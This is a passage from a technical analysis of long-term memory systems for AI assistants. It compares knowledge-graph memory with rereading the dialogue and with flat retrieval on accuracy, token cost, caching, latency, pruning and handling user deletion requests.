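| GraphRAG results | 70.6% | 67.2% | 49.2% | 61.9% |
| LExGraph results | 70.9% | 66.3% | 55.7% | 63.9% |
| LExGraph without links between branches | 67.3% | 65.6% | 49.6% | 60.5% |
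| LExGraph without neighbours | 67.6% | 65.2% | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| Annotated evidence only | 78.3% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 72.1% |

Adding neighbours raised accuracy by 4.3 points, so the links seem useful. The gain was 8.7 points on questions that compare steps of one kind, such as all the hypotheses, but only 1.1 points on questions that connect distant steps. We would expect the opposite if the system were mainly following long chains. The neighbours also gave the reader more text, and there was no control with the same amount of text from unlinked segments. The baselines do not include plain search over the raw dialogue.

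With GPT-6 Luna as the reader, LExGraph scored 64.0% and LightMem, which compresses and consolidates memories without a graph, scored 63.6%.

Building the benchmark from graphs probably favours LExGraph in particular. The dialogues finish each branch of the project before starting the next, so every new step continues something on the path from the original goal to the latest step. LExGraph only lets a new segment continue one on that path. The benchmark guarantees this order, but real users may return to a topic they left weeks ago. Graphs in general don't get the same advantage, since HippoRAG, which also uses a graph, scored 58.6%, almost the same as reading the whole dialogue.

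BEAM is a fairer test because Dai and colleagues didn't build it. On its shortest conversations, LExGraph scored 47.2% overall, compared with 43.6% for LightRAG, another graph system, and 43.3% for Mem0. On questions about changed facts, LExGraph scored 52.5% and Mem0 49.3%, a difference of only about one question out of 40. On multi-hop questions, Mem0 scored higher, with 49.3% to LExGraph's 45.1%.

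## When does building a graph cost less than rereading the dialogue?

A graph that answers no better than the full dialogue could still be worth building if it answers more cheaply. Rereading costs nothing in advance, but the model has to process every turn again for each question. A graph costs a lot to build and less for each question. It also needs upkeep when new turns arrive or the user wants something removed. If building takes B tokens, and a question takes G tokens with the graph and F with the full dialogue, the graph breaks even after

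N = B / (F − G)

questions.

### Breaking even on LoCoMo

Sun counted the tokens that language models read and wrote at each stage of the LoCoMo experiment. The averages are as follows.

| Stage | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting entities, per conversation | 373,139 | 42,564 | 415,703 |
| Finding the entities in a question | 611 | 53 | 664 |
| Answering the question | 1,382 | 8 | 1,390 |

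Answering a question from the graph therefore takes about 2,054 tokens. Rereading the dialogue takes 16,000 if it has the published average length, which papers such as Sheng and colleagues' repeat. Building the graph takes 416,000 tokens, so the two methods use the same total after 416,000 / (16,000 − 2,054), or about 30 questions.

The ten conversations in the data release seem to be longer than that. Sun's embedding model read 214,229 tokens to embed all their turns, or about 21,400 per conversation. At that length, the graph breaks even after 22 questions. It breaks even after 19 if we use Zhou and Han's count of 24,000 tokens. LoCoMo has about 199 questions per conversation, so on the benchmark the graph uses about 845,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 4.3 million for rereading. But few users will ask that many questions about their old conversations.

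Building the graph takes 19 tokens for every token of dialogue, mainly because Sun's system calls the extractor separately for almost every turn. A turn averages 36 tokens, but each call takes 635 tokens of input, and most of the rest is presumably repeated instructions. If one call handled ten turns with the same instructions and produced the same output as ten separate calls, building would take about 100,000 tokens, and the graph's total token use would match that of rereading after about five questions. However, the extractor might miss more facts.

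The calculation also assumes that the dialogue is finished. Without a graph, an assistant that consults its memory before every reply would reread the growing dialogue each time. With turns of 36 tokens, the total for rereading would exceed the total for building and searching Sun's graph after about 95 user messages, when the dialogue is only about 7,000 tokens long. In practice this would happen later, because a system with a graph also has to keep the current session in its context window.

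### Cached tokens and longer dialogues

Token counts overstate the cost of rereading when the provider caches prompts. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its computations and charge less for that part. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Rereading 16,000 cached tokens then costs as much as reading 1,600 tokens at full price. This is less than the cost of the 2,054 tokens used with the graph, so the graph never recovers the cost of building it.

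The next table extends this to longer dialogues, assuming that building the graph still takes 19.4 tokens per token of dialogue and that each question still takes 2,054 tokens. It excludes the first, uncached reading of the dialogue.

| Length of dialogue | Questions to break even, normal price | Questions to break even, cached at a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21,400 tokens (LoCoMo) | 22 | about 4,700 |
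| 115,000 tokens (LongMemEval-S) | 20 | about 236 |
| 1 million tokens | 20 | about 198 |

At the normal price, a longer dialogue hardly changes how many questions it takes before a graph costs less than rereading, because building and rereading costs grow together. The saving on each later question does rise, from about 19,000 tokens for LoCoMo to 113,000 for LongMemEval-S. With caching, length matters much more, because a short dialogue costs so little to reread that the graph saves almost nothing.

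The graph compares slightly worse in money than in tokens, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and extractors write a lot of output. Sun used OpenAI's August 2026 list prices for GPT-3.5 Turbo, $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, building the graph costs about 25 cents per conversation, and each question then costs about 0.11 cents. Rereading 21,400 tokens costs 1.07 cents, so the graph breaks even after 26 questions. If caching cuts the input price to a tenth, rereading also costs about 0.11 cents and the graph no longer saves money.

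*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) finds a result much more favourable to memory. Its cost model, which includes caching, compares rereading the full history with using a memory system built on Mem0. At 100,000 tokens, the memory system becomes cheaper after about ten turns, and sooner for longer histories. With Sun's building cost, that would take more than 200 questions. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price in this model too, breaking even after ten turns would fit a building cost of roughly two tokens per token of history, compared with Sun's 19. So the efficiency of the extractor matters at least as much as the length of the dialogue.

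The savings from caching also depend on how soon the user comes back. Providers usually keep a cache for a limited time, so someone who asks about Mara once every few weeks would pay the full price for rereading each time, while someone who asks ten questions in one sitting would pay it only for the first.

### Flat search is cheaper still

Building a graph never saves tokens over flat search if both give the reader the same number of turns. In Sun's experiment, answering a question takes about 1,390 tokens either way, but the graph takes 416,000 tokens to build and another 664 per question to find the entities. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if the answers improve, and Sun found that the graph retrieved more evidence but did not clearly improve the answers.

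A graph can still save tokens compared with a flat search that returns more text. With RAW-RAG, Bao and colleagues gave the reader about 2,725 more tokens per LoCoMo question than Sun's graph uses in total, so the graph would save as many tokens as it took to build after roughly 153 questions. This excludes RAW-RAG's reranker, which reads practically the whole conversation for every LoCoMo question. The reranker is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the reader, but it still adds to the cost of flat search.

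Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make a system faster. Liu and colleagues measured both token use and speed on LoCoMo, with Qwen3-8B as the reader. The last column spreads the build time over all 1,540 questions.

| System | Tokens per question | Seconds per question | Building, seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain retrieval | 3,430 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| LightMem | 819 | 2.99 | 1.48 |
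| Mem0 | 880 | 3.49 | 5.07 |
| LiCoMemory (graph) | 616 | 5.13 | 0.57 |
| EMem-G (graph) | 1,506 | 7.18 | 0.24 |
| QGMem | 1,209 | 5.94 | 1.09 |

QGMem uses about a third as many tokens as plain retrieval but takes 2.1 seconds longer to answer. All three systems that use graphs are slower than the three that don't, even LiCoMemory, which uses the fewest tokens. The building times look small because they are spread over LoCoMo's 154 such questions per conversation. QGMem's 1.09 seconds per question comes to about 168 seconds per conversation, or about 17 seconds per question if a user asks only ten. The comparison doesn't include the tokens used for building, so we can't work out QGMem's break-even point in tokens.

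Nearly all of the delay in Sun's graph search came from using a language model to identify the entities in each question, rather than from following the graph's edges. The search averaged 1.51 seconds per question, but only 0.005 seconds when the system had already seen the question and saved its entities. Ordinary software could match names instead, but it would miss descriptions such as "my sister".

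### How long building takes

Bao and colleagues timed six systems on ten MEME episodes with 110 questions, leaving out the time to generate answers.

| System | Building, total seconds | Search, seconds per question | Building and search, total seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-RAG | 50 | 2.3 | 306 |
| EMem | 1,082 | 4.4 | 1,562 |
| MemOS | 2,592 | 1.6 | 2,770 |
| MemMachine | 3,104 | 3.7 | 3,516 |
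| Mem0 | 4,025 | 1.1 | 4,143 |
| EverMemOS | 8,218 | 9.9 | 9,301 |

Mem0 searches faster than RAW-RAG, but it would have to answer more than 300 questions per episode to make up for the time spent building its memory. None of these systems stores a knowledge graph in the versions tested, so the figures show how much time a language model needs to process the dialogue in advance, whether or not the result is a graph.

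RAW-RAG took 0.33 hours to load one BEAM conversation of about a million tokens. The other systems that finished took between 3.25 hours (MemOS) and 26.95 hours (Memora). The conversation has 1,710 messages, so Memora averaged about 57 seconds per message and RAW-RAG about 0.7. A system can load messages in the background while the user reads and types, so Memora might just keep up with a slow conversation. But the user may ask about something the system hasn't stored yet, and importing an old history of this length would take Memora more than a day.

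Bao and colleagues also measured how many tokens and how much time graph links add to RAW-RAG. On 11 sets of MemoryAgentBench questions, plain RAW-RAG used no language-model tokens before answering and finished building and searching in 12 minutes. The version with links used 109.3 million tokens and took 4.3 hours. The model had to compare each new piece of text with earlier ones, so it read about 14 tokens for every token of new text. The version that extracted atomic facts used only 46.3 million tokens but took 8.8 hours, probably because it wrote 22.3 million of them, compared with 3.7 million for the links, and models write much more slowly than they read.

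### Upkeep and pruning

The system has to extract information from each new turn and compare it with what it has already stored. In the graph that Rusu and colleagues built, the system first does a quick check for an existing node with the same title as the new one. If there is none, it compares the new node's embedding with every other node's, so each addition takes longer as the graph grows. Liu and colleagues limit the number of comparisons in QGMem by testing each new fact against only its 20 nearest neighbours when linking changes over time.

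The graph also takes up far more space than the dialogue. Sun's ten graphs occupy 21.7 megabytes and their search indexes another 29.9, while the text would need about one megabyte at four characters per token. Storing this much data is cheap, but the total cost becomes significant for a service with millions of users.

Rusu and colleagues tried to control this growth by pruning. They gave each node the score

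score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × age

Recency halves every 90 days after the system last used the node, and the age term halves every 1,000 turns after the system created the node. Frequency depends on how often the system has used the node, and centrality depends on how many edges the node has. The system removes nodes that score below 0.10, along with their edges.

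They tested this on a single graph built from the histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions.

| | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | 27,021 | 24,368 | −9.8% |
| Edges | 46,538 | 43,978 | −5.5% |
| Size | 440.6 MB | 398.6 MB | −9.5% |
| F1 | 0.292 | 0.293 | +0.001 |
| Answers accepted by the judge | 30.0% | 28.4% | −1.6 points |

Pruning 9.8% of the nodes didn't change F1, and the 95% interval for the change in the judge's score runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. Only 30% of the questions were answered correctly before pruning, so if each correct answer depended on one node, removing the same share of nodes at random would lower the judge's score by about 2.9 points, which is within the interval. Rusu and colleagues didn't test random pruning, so we don't know whether their pruning score is any better at choosing which nodes to remove.

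Pruning could easily remove the date of the Halden clinic's summer closure. If the user mentions the date once and then doesn't bring it up for a year and 3,000 turns, recency and age would contribute only 0.046 to its score. The other two terms would add little for a rarely used fact with a single edge, yet Mara's chain can't reach 3 July without it. Pruning also doesn't reduce the work of building the graph, since the system has already extracted the node. It doesn't shorten the prompt much either, because this system already limits the reader to 15 nodes.

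### What a deletion request involves

Deleting something at the user's request is harder than pruning, because the system has to remove every copy. Suppose the user wants the assistant to forget where Mara has worked. If the system deletes only the triples, the extractor will store the same facts again from the dialogue the next time someone rebuilds the graph. If it deletes only the sentences in the dialogue, the assistant can still use the triples to answer questions about where she worked. The information may also survive in summaries, entity descriptions, embeddings, backups and the assistant's own replies, such as one saying that Mara is off from 3 July because the Halden clinic shuts.

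Deleting a turn is easier when facts are linked to their sources. QGMem stores each fact with the piece of dialogue that supports it, so the system can find the facts that came from a deleted turn, but that piece of dialogue is another copy to delete. QGMem also has a language model combine related facts into a record of how something changed, such as Mara's move from the Halden clinic to Bergen General. Removing one job from that record means rewriting it from the remaining facts. Sun's graph keeps each turn as its own node, so the system could delete the turn, its links and any entity that no other turn mentions without calling a language model.

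Raw-dialogue search has fewer copies to remove than a graph, but they can be harder to find. RAW-RAG's windows overlap, so one sentence may be in two of them, and the system would have to cut and embed both windows again. RAW-RAG also has no list of the turns about Mara, whereas a graph links her node to all of them except those where the extractor failed to recognise her.

Zep marks a fact as ended but keeps it in the store, which doesn't satisfy a deletion request. Sun advises anyone using the method on real conversations to set rules for consent, retention, deletion and access, but didn't study the deletion of sensitive memories. Bao and colleagues also leave privacy and deletion to future work, so neither study measures how much a deletion would add to upkeep.
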